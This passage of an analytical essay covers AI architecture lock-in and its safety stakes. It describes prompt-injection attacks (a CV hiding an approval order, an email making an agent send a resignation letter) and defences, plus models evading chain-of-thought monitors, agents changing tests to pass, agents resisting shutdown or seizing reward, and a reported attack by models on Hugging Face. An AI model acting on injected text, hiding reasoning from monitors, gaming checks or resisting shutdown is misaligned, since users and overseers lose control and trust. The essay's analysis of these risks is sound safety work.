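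The chipmaker AMD plans to buy World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, for 8.2 billion dollars in shares, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Nvidia's venture arm has invested in Reactor, a start-up that makes software for running world models and has raised 74 million dollars. These sums don't show what share of AI research goes to alternatives, because large companies also fund them internally, as Google did with text diffusion and Nvidia does with its own world models.

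Products are at an early stage. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says AMI Labs is still doing research and has announced no products or timetable. World Labs has a product called Marble, which generates environments that users can explore.

In a September 2026 lecture in Paris, LeCun said that language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He proposes JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), which learns an internal representation of a scene and predicts how that representation will change, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word. Given a video of a falling glass, JEPA should predict that the glass will break without having to predict where every splinter lands.

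LeCun's objection applies to the third level, language models that learn mainly from text. JEPA models are neural networks, and the ones Meta built for images and video while he worked there were transformers. Even if he is right, the two levels below could stay much as they are.

LeCun also criticises the industry for putting nearly all its effort into one approach. *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which he warns of a dead end after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. The sums invested support this claim about lock-in better than they support his claim about intelligence. Language models have kept improving, and he gives no date by which they should stop. Tech Times reports that recent papers from his circle support JEPA's training goal but show that current models remain brittle.

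Some younger researchers agree with him about where to work. O'Brien reports that Louis Castricato left Brown University in his eighth year of studying language models to start a world-model company, because he thought the fundamental research on language models was over and only applications remained. The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a similar search for alternatives.

### How quickly could a new paradigm take over?

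Alexander's essay replies to people who dismiss the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, because they think AGI needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that it does, and asks how much would have to change. He pictures AI methods as a family tree, in which AGI and today's chatbots share some common ancestor. LeCun would go back to before the transformer appeared in 2017 but keep deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

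To estimate when the next big change will come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. One version of the rule, which reproduces his figures, gives the chance that a new paradigm arrives within x years as

x ÷ (T + x).

The transformer has led for nine years, so the chance of another advance as big is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

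The rule uses only age. It leaves out increasing returns, which would make a lead last longer, and the growing number of researchers, which Alexander thinks will shorten it. It also assumes that change comes in distinct steps. Linear attention does not fit this assumption easily, since it has replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in some models without anyone announcing a new paradigm.

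His argument about companies matters more for lock-in. He writes that companies will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and then scaling will continue. On this view, companies are choosing to concentrate on language models and would reverse that choice as soon as scaling stopped improving them.

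The history of linear attention partly supports him. Moonshot went from a test model to one nearly 60 times larger in nine months, because it had the computers and knew how to scale. But researchers had spent five years improving linear attention before it beat full attention. A few months is a plausible estimate for a proposal that has reached that stage and runs on existing chips. World models are probably further behind, because their developers need different training data and have not agreed on what a world model should do.

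Pretrained language models therefore have a very large lead, but they are not yet locked in. Companies pursuing other approaches can still raise a billion dollars for research without a product, and a world model that did profitable work better than a language model would attract much more. But these companies may not get that far on budgets that the leaders spend in weeks.

### Reinforcement learning and agents

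Reinforcement learning shows how quickly one level can change while the levels below it stay the same. Developers began using people's ratings to train chatbots in 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1. It later reported that the computing for R1's reinforcement learning cost about 294,000 dollars, on top of about 6 million for the pretrained model. Both figures leave out earlier experiments, but reinforcement learning was clearly cheap to add.

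Its scale has grown since then. Moonshot trained K3 on practical tasks inside 51 million small virtual computers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

Reinforcement learning has also made pretrained language models more valuable and prolonged their use. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and an untrained network that produces random tokens would almost never write a working program. The shift to reinforcement learning since 2024 nevertheless shows that training methods are not locked in. Competitors copied the method within months because it worked, which looks like convergence on a better design. A company that found something better could replace the reinforcement learning stage without starting again.

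The newest level is the agent, which combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and keeps a record of its work. Moonshot tested K3 in Anthropic's harness as well as its own, so companies can mix models and harnesses from different suppliers. But K3 is designed to receive a full record of its earlier reasoning, and Moonshot warns that the model's work may become very unstable if a user switches to it from another model halfway through a task.

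None of the main rivals proposes to give up agents, and LeCun's definition of a world model assumes that there will be an agent. The kind of model inside the agent and the way it uses tools could still change. Customers are more likely than developers to cause lock-in, as companies build their procedures around how today's agents behave.

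## Could AI lock in a design that is harder to make safe?

Companies that build their procedures around today's agents also take on the weaknesses of the underlying models. Two features of the present design worry safety researchers: language models read instructions and data in one stream of text, and developers train agents to maximise a reward. Models also do part of their reasoning in words that people can read, which helps safety researchers, but there is a risk that developers will give this up.

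### Text that acts as a command

Suppose a recruiter asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which outside text acts as an instruction to the model. The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

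SQL injection is an older attack on databases. Many websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a form into a database command, so a visitor could read or change the whole database by typing part of a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Processors that block data from running as instructions give similar protection against buffer overflows.

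These repairs work because databases and processors handle instructions and data differently. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers put markers around the user's words and train the model to give those words priority over text from sources such as web pages. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency the model learned from examples. A token doesn't show who wrote it, much as an address in C doesn't show where an array ends.

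David C therefore thinks developers will probably never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they can fix SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its powers, such as a compiler that overwrote its company's billing records. Narrower permissions would have solved the compiler's problem, but permissions can't control which sentences a language model obeys.

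OpenAI has said much the same about Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and says it will probably never be fully solved. OpenAI responds by patching the agent repeatedly. It used reinforcement learning to train another language model to attack the agent. This model tests each attack in a simulator and revises it based on how the agent would respond. In one case, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks this model had found.

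Patching does help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor. But attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, because

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

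If the success rate falls to one in 100,000, the chance drops to 1 percent, but the attacker may be able to send 100,000 messages. Separating commands from data in a database stops all of these attempts.

OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out of websites when the agent doesn't need access, check its confirmation requests and give it narrow instructions. The Decoder, an AI news site, objected to the comparison with scams, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the developer can repair the model. The objection is fair because, as with memory errors, much of the harm falls on people who cannot fix the cause.

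### Putting the separation outside the model

The strongest defences are in the ordinary software around the model. David C advises developers to limit what a model can do instead of relying on filters on its input, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. He cites the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more powers than that person has. A stranger can't send money from the user's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

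Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed a fuller version, CaMeL, in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, recording where each piece of information came from and checking that record before each action. In the Atlas example, the plan would contain only an out-of-office reply. The malicious email might spoil the reply's wording, but it couldn't add a resignation letter. In a standard test for agents, the protected system completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one.

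This works for tasks that the user can describe in advance. It works badly when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, such as by doing what a colleague's email asks. The outside text is then meant as an instruction, and something has to judge whether to follow it.

The single stream is hard to replace because it also makes language models flexible, letting users paste in any text and describe in ordinary words what to do with it. The weakness doesn't depend on attention. Hybrids with linear attention and text diffusion models read their prompts in the same way, so the changes developers are already making to the transformer won't remove it. Egor Zverev and colleagues tried a deeper change in 2025, rotating the internal vectors that represent data so that the model could tell them apart from instructions. Their models confused the two less often, but a model still has to learn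 to respect the difference, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

David C warns that AI agents could repeat the history of SQL injection. Attackers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins. Agents are newer than databases were in 2010, so companies can still set tight permissions for agents before their procedures depend on loose ones.

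### Reasoning that people can read

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalled that ten years ago researchers expected capable agents to reason in vectors that nobody could read. Instead, the leading agents came from language models, which write down their intermediate steps, called the chain of thought. Korbak considers this luck. If so, developers gained an important safety advantage of today's AI through a choice they made for other reasons.

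*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by about forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, explains why transformers need to write out some intermediate results. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers, and each layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens. A result from the top layer can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again.

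If a model with 100 layers answers immediately, its longest chain of dependent steps is about 100 layers. If it writes 1,000 tokens of notes first, the chain can be up to 100,000 layers. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which people can usually follow because the model learned to write from human language.

Korbak and colleagues did not claim that a model's written reasoning shows everything. A model can do some reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. But models that cheated in training or fell for prompt injections have often written down what they were doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction,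 and investigators later worked out what had happened partly from the models' written reasoning.

The paper called this opportunity fragile for several reasons:

- Developers now rely more on rewards for correct results and less on text that people wrote or judged. With enough of this training, a model's notes could drift away from ordinary language.
- If developers reward the notes themselves, for instance for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write notes that no longer reflect how it reaches its decisions.
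- A new architecture could let a model do long reasoning in its internal vectors, with no need for notes.

### Why developers might give it up

Writing notes is a slow way to think. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000. Most of that capacity is probably not useful, but reducing a vector to a single token still loses a lot of information.

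A looped transformer passes information through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a model that uses 100 layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in some studies looped transformers used 50 to 90 percent less computing to match standard ones.

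In early September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the paper's authors, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4. Hashim (2026) points out in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model of that depth should still have to write down much of its reasoning. The example supports this, since doubling the depth extends the longest unwritten chain from 100 layers to 200, while writing 1,000 tokens of notes allows a chain of 100,000.

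Depth is not the only factor, however, because a better model may do more with the same number of layers. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds than the next best model of completing a reasoning task without notes. If the other model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

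OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests, Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to. In the same safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is better aligned and more likely to stay within the limits it has been given. But researchers also read the reasoning to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, so when the reasoning reveals less, they have less reason to trust good test results.

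It is less clear how much of the decline comes from looping. An ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would have the same depth as a looped one, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats it as an open question whether looping hides reasoning at all. Pachocki argued that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports him. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, and models with some changes of architecture, could do more reasoning without notes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could give models more control over what they wrote. These are indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they led the researchers to expect monitoring to get harder as models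 grow.

So developers could lose readable reasoning even if they only improve today's architecture. The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI reported was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Could developers go back?

Readable reasoning is not firmly established. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, so developers have had only a few years to build their safety work around readable reasoning. They also have commercial reasons to abandon it. If looping cuts computing by 50 to 90 percent, a company that goes back to a standard transformer needs two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it. The developer gets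 both benefits, while everyone shares the risk from agents that nobody can supervise.

Going back to standard transformers would be technically easy, because looped transformers are closely related to them and a company could switch back with its next model. But each company has reason to wait for the others to switch first. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy looping and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

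There is no good replacement for the notes yet. Researchers can study the activity inside a network directly, but according to Understanding AI this has produced few practical ways to supervise models, so it is safer to measure the notes' loss early. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified information on how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, including the longest chain of steps a model can take without writing anything down. The 2025 paper had recommended that developers test how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on their evaluations by the time a model goes on the market, but this does not give the office power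 to choose the architecture.

People inside the companies disagree as well. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, all of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper. In a joint letter, the three asked OpenAI and other companies not to make models any harder to monitor while the companies rely on monitoring for safety. Korbak believes he lost his job for raising such concerns. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was not about safety concerns.

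### Agents that learn from rewards

In 2019 someone asked on an online forum for AI safety researchers what lock-in might look like in AI research. They were looking for choices that had large effects for decades and that a small, far-sighted group could have changed. They offered two examples and admitted both were weak.

One was the programming language Python, which nearly all machine-learning researchers use. In another history they might have used OCaml, whose strict checks catch some mistakes before a program runs. The questioner doubted that the choice mattered much for safety.

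The other example was reinforcement learning with a reward that researchers write down in advance. It is hard to write a rule that captures what people want in a complicated situation. The questioner imagined researchers getting used to rewards that more or less worked, building their software and textbooks around them, and eventually combining the results into a very powerful AI. Safer alternatives would remain obscure, including learning from human examples and reward modelling, in which a second model learns from people's judgements what to reward. But the questioner expected researchers to switch quickly if a leading laboratory showed that reward modelling worked better.

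Later events partly confirmed this expectation. Reward modelling became the usual way to refine chatbots, but the reasoning models that followed relied heavily on automatic checks, which brought back rules written in advance. Developers changed methods twice in a few years, each time mainly because the new method worked better rather than because it was safer.

Automatic checks can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem, an agent solves it properly once and gets the tests to pass some other way ten times, perhaps by changing them. Both kinds of attempt earn the same reward. If training makes rewarded behaviour more common in proportion to how often it already occurs, about 91 percent of the attempts that pass will be shortcuts. Developers can fix the tests once they notice the problem, and reading the agent's written reasoning is one of the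 best ways to notice it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think the problem is deeper than faulty tests. People cannot state everything they care about, and an agent may learn a goal that fits the training examples but leads it to act differently in other situations. Almost any goal also gives an agent reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. They cite theoretical work showing that an agent able to seize control of its reward mechanism would earn the most reward by doing so and protecting itself.

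The theoretical result applies to an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. Training might instead leave an agent with habits that earned reward in the past, and those habits may not include taking over the reward mechanism. Nobody yet knows how to predict which kind of agent a training run will produce.

### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. People could ask it about an imagined world in which it does not exist, to keep its predictions from influencing events. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing to make it safer, because the training problem has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. They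 cite experiments suggesting that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing.

One objection is that customers pay for agents because agents finish the work. A Scientist AI could tell a programmer how likely a change is to break a program, but the programmer would still have to make the change. A company that sold only Scientist AIs would probably lose customers to competitors that sold agents. Someone could also turn a good enough Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

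Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An ordinary agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the software blocks the action if the probability is too high. A company could then keep selling agents, so this version has a much better chance of being adopted. But the limit on the probability of harm has to be very strict. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, there could still be three or four serious harms a year. The guardrail's estimates would also have to be accurate for rare events, for which there is little data.

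Nobody has built a Scientist AI that could compete with leading models, so it is hard to say how capable one would be or whether it would be safer. Like an untried reactor design, it has few known faults partly because it has no operating history.

### Patching and rebuilding

| Feature | Patch around it | What the patch leaves | What a new foundation would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream for instructions and data | Permissions and checks in software outside the model | Tasks in which the agent must act on outside text | Models that keep the source of each token separate, probably from pretraining onwards |
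| Reward-trained agents | Better tests, human approval and guardrails | An agent whose goals nobody can verify | Another method in place of reinforcement learning, or systems without goals |
| Reasoning that nobody can read, if developers adopt it | Monitoring of actions and internal activity | Plans that look harmless until the last step | A return to written reasoning, at a higher computing cost |

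Prompt injection is the best candidate for patching because outside software can limit what a model does without understanding the model. For example, a bank can stop an agent from sending money to a new account without knowing why the agent tried. Problems caused by reward training are harder to patch, because a guardrail or a person has to judge whether each action is harmful, and an agent more capable than its supervisor may do things the supervisor can't evaluate.

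Replacing reinforcement learning might take little re-engineering or computing, since it is a separate stage of training and accounted for only a small part of the computing used to train DeepSeek's R1. But no safer method yet produces equally useful agents. This is more a gap in knowledge than a case of lock-in, although the money going into agents makes it less likely that someone will fill it.

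Unreadable reasoning would weaken the patches for reward-trained agents, because supervisors would have to judge actions without seeing the reasons for them. It would also come closer than the reactors did to third-degree path dependence, an error that people could have remedied. Engineers in the 1950s did not know which reactor would turn out best, whereas AI developers described this risk in print before most of them had taken it. The feasibility of a remedy depends on whether competitors can agree to give up some efficiency and whether, even then, reasoning would stay readable as models scale further.

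## When can the choice of a technology still be changed?

Leaving a technology usually costs more the more people have adopted it. The earlier example of identical adopters shows how fast the cost can grow. A gives each adopter a payoff of 10 plus 0.1 for each past adoption of A, and B gives 8 plus 0.3 for each past adoption of B. Someone who wants B to win has to pay each new adopter the difference between the two payoffs until B is worth choosing without the subsidy.

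### The cost of delay

If nobody has adopted either technology yet, the seven payments described earlier are enough:

2 + 1.7 + 1.4 + 1.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 7.7.

In a hypothetical example, technology A is worth 11 to the next adopter once ten people have adopted it, while B, which nobody has adopted, is worth 8. Getting the next person to choose B therefore takes a subsidy of 3. Each adoption of B raises its value by 0.3, so each later subsidy is 0.3 smaller, and B catches up after ten subsidies totalling 16.5. If 100 people have already adopted A, it is worth 20, and B needs forty subsidies that start at 12 and total 246.

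| Past adoptions of A | First payment | Number of payments | Total | Later adopters needed to make the switch worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 7.7 | More than 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 16.5 | More than 31 |
| 100 | 12 | 40 | 246 | More than 121 |

If A's advantage at the start of the programme is g, the total is roughly

g² ÷ 0.6 + g ÷ 2.

The cost depends on the square of A's advantage because a larger advantage requires larger payments and more of them. Between the tenth and the hundredth adoption, A's advantage quadruples and the cost rises fifteenfold.

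The last column shows whether later adopters would gain enough from B to make up for its poor start. In a market that will eventually have 1,000 adopters, switching is worthwhile until about 490 of them have taken A. By then the payments would total more than 4,300, so a switch can become too expensive for anyone to organise long before it stops being worthwhile.

The example makes the payer's task look too easy, because it assumes that nobody adopts A while they are paying. A real incumbent would keep selling and improving.

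Real costs of delay are also harder to see, because people pay them as repairs. David's example was the millennium bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies put off the repair for as long as they could, and he cited an estimate of $300 billion for the work. At each point, patching a system looks cheaper than starting again, and it often is. David complained that economists treat the existing system as given and count only the next patch, when they should add up all the patches since the original choice.

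### Arthur's advice to governments

Arthur thought a government could usually leave the market to show which technology is better when returns diminish. When returns increase, it can't rely on the market for this, and the timing of any help becomes crucial. A government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the very start, which works best if that technology is already close to winning.

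Later subsidies tend to do either too little or too much. Suppose ten people have adopted A and the government has 10 to spend on B. It can pay three adopters the 3, 2.7 and 2.4 they need to choose B, but it can't then pay the 2.1 the fourth would need. Everyone after that chooses A, and the three who took the money are stuck with a technology nobody else uses. With a budget of 16.5, every later adopter would have chosen B. Arthur saw the same difficulty in subsidies meant to keep road and rail freight in balance, since a small subsidy won't revive the mode that has fallen behind and a large subsidy may drive out the other.

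Arthur also considered giving pioneers a right to compensation from later users. But a right that covers one variant of a design is easy to get around, and a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourages others from exploring it. Alternatively, a government could pay people to adopt and develop promising technologies that few others are using. Arthur warned that the eventual return is hard to judge, citing the arguments over solar energy subsidies. He also pointed out that exploring many unknown technologies has obvious costs, as does being stuck with a bad one.

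### Power before knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

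Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This favours small units, short construction times and low fixed costs. Large nuclear stations do badly by this standard. AI meets it only in part, because developers replace their models every few months but commit to chips and data centres for years.

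Knowing about a harm early weakens the dilemma, but it does not always lead to quick change. Oil companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923. Within two years, workers had died making the additive and public health specialists were warning about the exhaust fumes. But the companies profited from the additive, and the specialists could not yet prove how much it harmed the public. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did so until 2021.

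David examined the timing of government action in *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987), a chapter about technical standards for things such as computer operating systems, mobile phones and smart cards. He named three difficulties:

- **The narrow window.** A government can influence the outcome at moderate cost only for a short time, before one system's lead becomes too large.
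- **The blind giant.** Officials have the most power during that time, which is also when they know least about the alternatives.
- **The angry orphans.** Whatever wins, some people will already have invested in a system that suppliers stop supporting.

David advised governments, which he called blind giants, to keep the choice open until they know more. They can do this by preventing any system from becoming too entrenched, if necessary by supporting one that is behind, and should use the time to learn. Meanwhile, users have to put up with several incompatible systems for longer, so a government must also recognise when it would learn too little from further waiting to justify the inconvenience. American utilities did the opposite in the 1960s when they ordered dozens of large reactors before any of that size had run.

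David recommended helping the orphans with devices that connect the old system to the new one, like the converters that let New York's direct-current customers keep their motors. Language models already have orphans of a kind. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. They missed GPT-4o's manner, which suggests that users can resist a change even when the new system does the same job.

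### Steering research

Subsidising buyers can help a technology that is behind, and so can changing what researchers work on. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) models this with an economy that can make goods using a dirty technology or a clean one, where scientists choose which to improve. Each improvement builds on earlier ones, so improving the more advanced technology is usually worth more. If the dirty technology starts ahead and the two are good substitutes, scientists keep working on the dirty one, which gets further ahead.

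A government can break the cycle by taxing pollution and subsidising clean research. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, the government can stop once the clean one has improved enough that scientists choose it because it pays better. If they are weaker substitutes, people continue to want the dirty one for some purposes, and the government may have to intervene permanently.

Delay also prolongs the transition. Suppose that research improves whichever technology it focuses on by 2 percent a year, and that the clean technology starts out half as productive as the dirty one. The clean technology then needs 35 years of research to catch up. If the government waits ten years, the dirty technology improves by another 22 percent and the clean one needs 45 years. The economy grows more slowly throughout the catch-up period, because the technology most people use has stopped improving.

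Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Martin and Van Reenen (2016) tested the idea on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using patents from about 3,400 companies and individual inventors. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and patents on petrol and diesel engines as dirty. Fuel prices, including tax, differ between countries, and companies sell in different places, so the researchers estimated the price that mattered to each company by weighting national prices according to where the company had filed patents in the past.

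Companies facing a 10 percent higher fuel price filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies that already had many dirty patents tended to file more of them, and so did companies whose inventors lived in countries where others were doing dirty research. The effect of research subsidies was less clear.

The researchers then simulated higher fuel taxes. They estimated that if fuel prices had risen 40 percent above their 2005 level, the accumulated stock of clean inventions would have overtaken the dirty stock in about 15 years. The direct effect of such a rise is about 40 percent more clean patents and nearly a fifth fewer dirty ones each year. The rest of the shift comes from companies building on their own and each other's clean inventions. The same feedback that kept the industry on petrol engines would have sped up the change once it began.

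This is good evidence that prices can redirect research, though patents don't show which cars were made. It also comes from the car industry, where researchers could tell clean technology from dirty by reading the patents. Nobody has an equally simple way to sort AI research into safer and less safe.

Acemoglu and colleagues' condition about substitutes is still useful for AI. A safer architecture that could do the same work as a transformer would be a close substitute, so it might need only temporary support. A system that answers questions but takes no actions, like Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, is a poor substitute for an agent and would probably need support for as long as customers wanted agents.

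### Has anyone steered a technology on purpose?

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, doubted that a technology's importance gives people much influence over it. He argued that it is very hard to say what anyone could have done early in the history of steam, steel or electricity that would have had a lasting and foreseeable benefit. For example, he could not think of much that an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well for people today.

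Garfinkel also thought that lock-in lasting centuries was rare, and that the clearest examples were major religions. Even someone able to lock something in would struggle to know what would still be good in a very different world. He was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, because it could plausibly help and perhaps fewer than a hundred people were doing it with the very long term in mind.

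His standard is much stricter than most of the cases here require. Light-water reactors have dominated for about sixty years, which is short compared with the life of a religion but long enough to affect several generations. Individuals can also redirect a technology, as Rickover did for nuclear power when he chose a reactor for submarines.

Garfinkel's point about foresight is stronger. Remington's engineers didn't imagine touch-typing manuals, and neither side in the video contest foresaw how important film rental would become. The people who made the decisive choices were mostly solving a smaller problem. The successful cases of deliberate steering, such as the Southern railways and Google's move to Rust, started from a defect everybody could already see. It seems much easier to steer away from a known flaw than towards the best technology overall.

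In 2025 participants in an online forum for AI safety researchers argued about whether better precedents existed. The discussion began with a proposal to develop safer kinds of AI that the leading companies could switch to, on the reasoning that they would be more willing to take warning signs seriously if switching were easier. One participant thought it would be too hard to make such an alternative competitive. Another asked for a case in which humanity had deliberately and successfully steered towards a technology that was safer but significantly less competitive.

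Others replied with a long list of suggestions, but the challenger wanted only a technology built on a different principle that could replace one that harmed the public. The table shows whether some of the suggestions meet that standard.

| Suggestion | What happened | Does it meet the challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable explosives | Chemists developed explosives that go off only with a detonator | No, because buyers also found them more useful |
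| Biological weapons | Most states renounced them in a 1972 treaty | Partly, but nothing replaced them and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme |
| Leaded petrol | Governments banned it one country at a time | Largely, but decades after the first warnings |
| CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans | Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production because the gases damage the ozone layer | Yes, since manufacturers switched to substitutes that often cost more |
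| Solar power | Governments subsidised it while it was far more expensive than coal | Yes, though it took decades |

The phase-out of CFCs is the best example of replacing an established technology, but it had unusual advantages. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, and the companies expected to sell the substitutes. The substitutes were safer for the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

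The challenger thought solar power was the best example but doubted how much it showed, because it supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy and cheap solar panels might have come from general technical progress anyway. There is some evidence against the second doubt. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, attributed about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. This estimate depends on how much the market would have grown without those policies, which nobody can observe. But solar power was very expensive when the subsidies began and is now one of the cheapest sources of electricity, so the doubts Arthur reported in 1983 were too pessimistic.

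The wording of the challenge also excludes some successes. If support works, the safer technology becomes competitive, and people looking back no longer see a sacrifice. A fairer test is whether the technology was less competitive when support began. Solar power and electric cars both pass that test.

One participant argued that AI differs from all of these because a serious enough failure could leave no chance to try again. If that is right, it is not very reassuring that governments have acted on other technologies after decades of visible harm.

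### What would close a window in AI, and what would reopen it?

Specialised chips could bring forward one deadline for changing AI architecture. If most new computing capacity ran only transformers, the choice of a different architecture would effectively have to be made while those chips were still being designed, years before anyone could buy them.

Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months. The first version had no standard way to check who was connecting to a remote tool, and a revision in March 2025 added one. A tool's output still generally reaches the model as text in the same stream as the user's instructions. Adding a trustworthy record of where each piece of text came from would be fairly easy while a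 few companies maintain the main software. Once thousands of companies have built tools without it, the change could be as slow as the effort to sign the internet's routes. A shared protocol also helps rival model developers, because a company can switch models without rebuilding its tools.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about architecture, training data, interfaces and whether to publish a model's weights will leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. His argument is conceptual and offers no measurements, but such imprints are plausible because developers train new models partly on text from older ones. He also expects workers, suppliers and investors whose income depends on today's AI companies to form a bloc that defends the existing systems. Such a bloc could prevent a change of technology even after the technical obstacles were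 gone.

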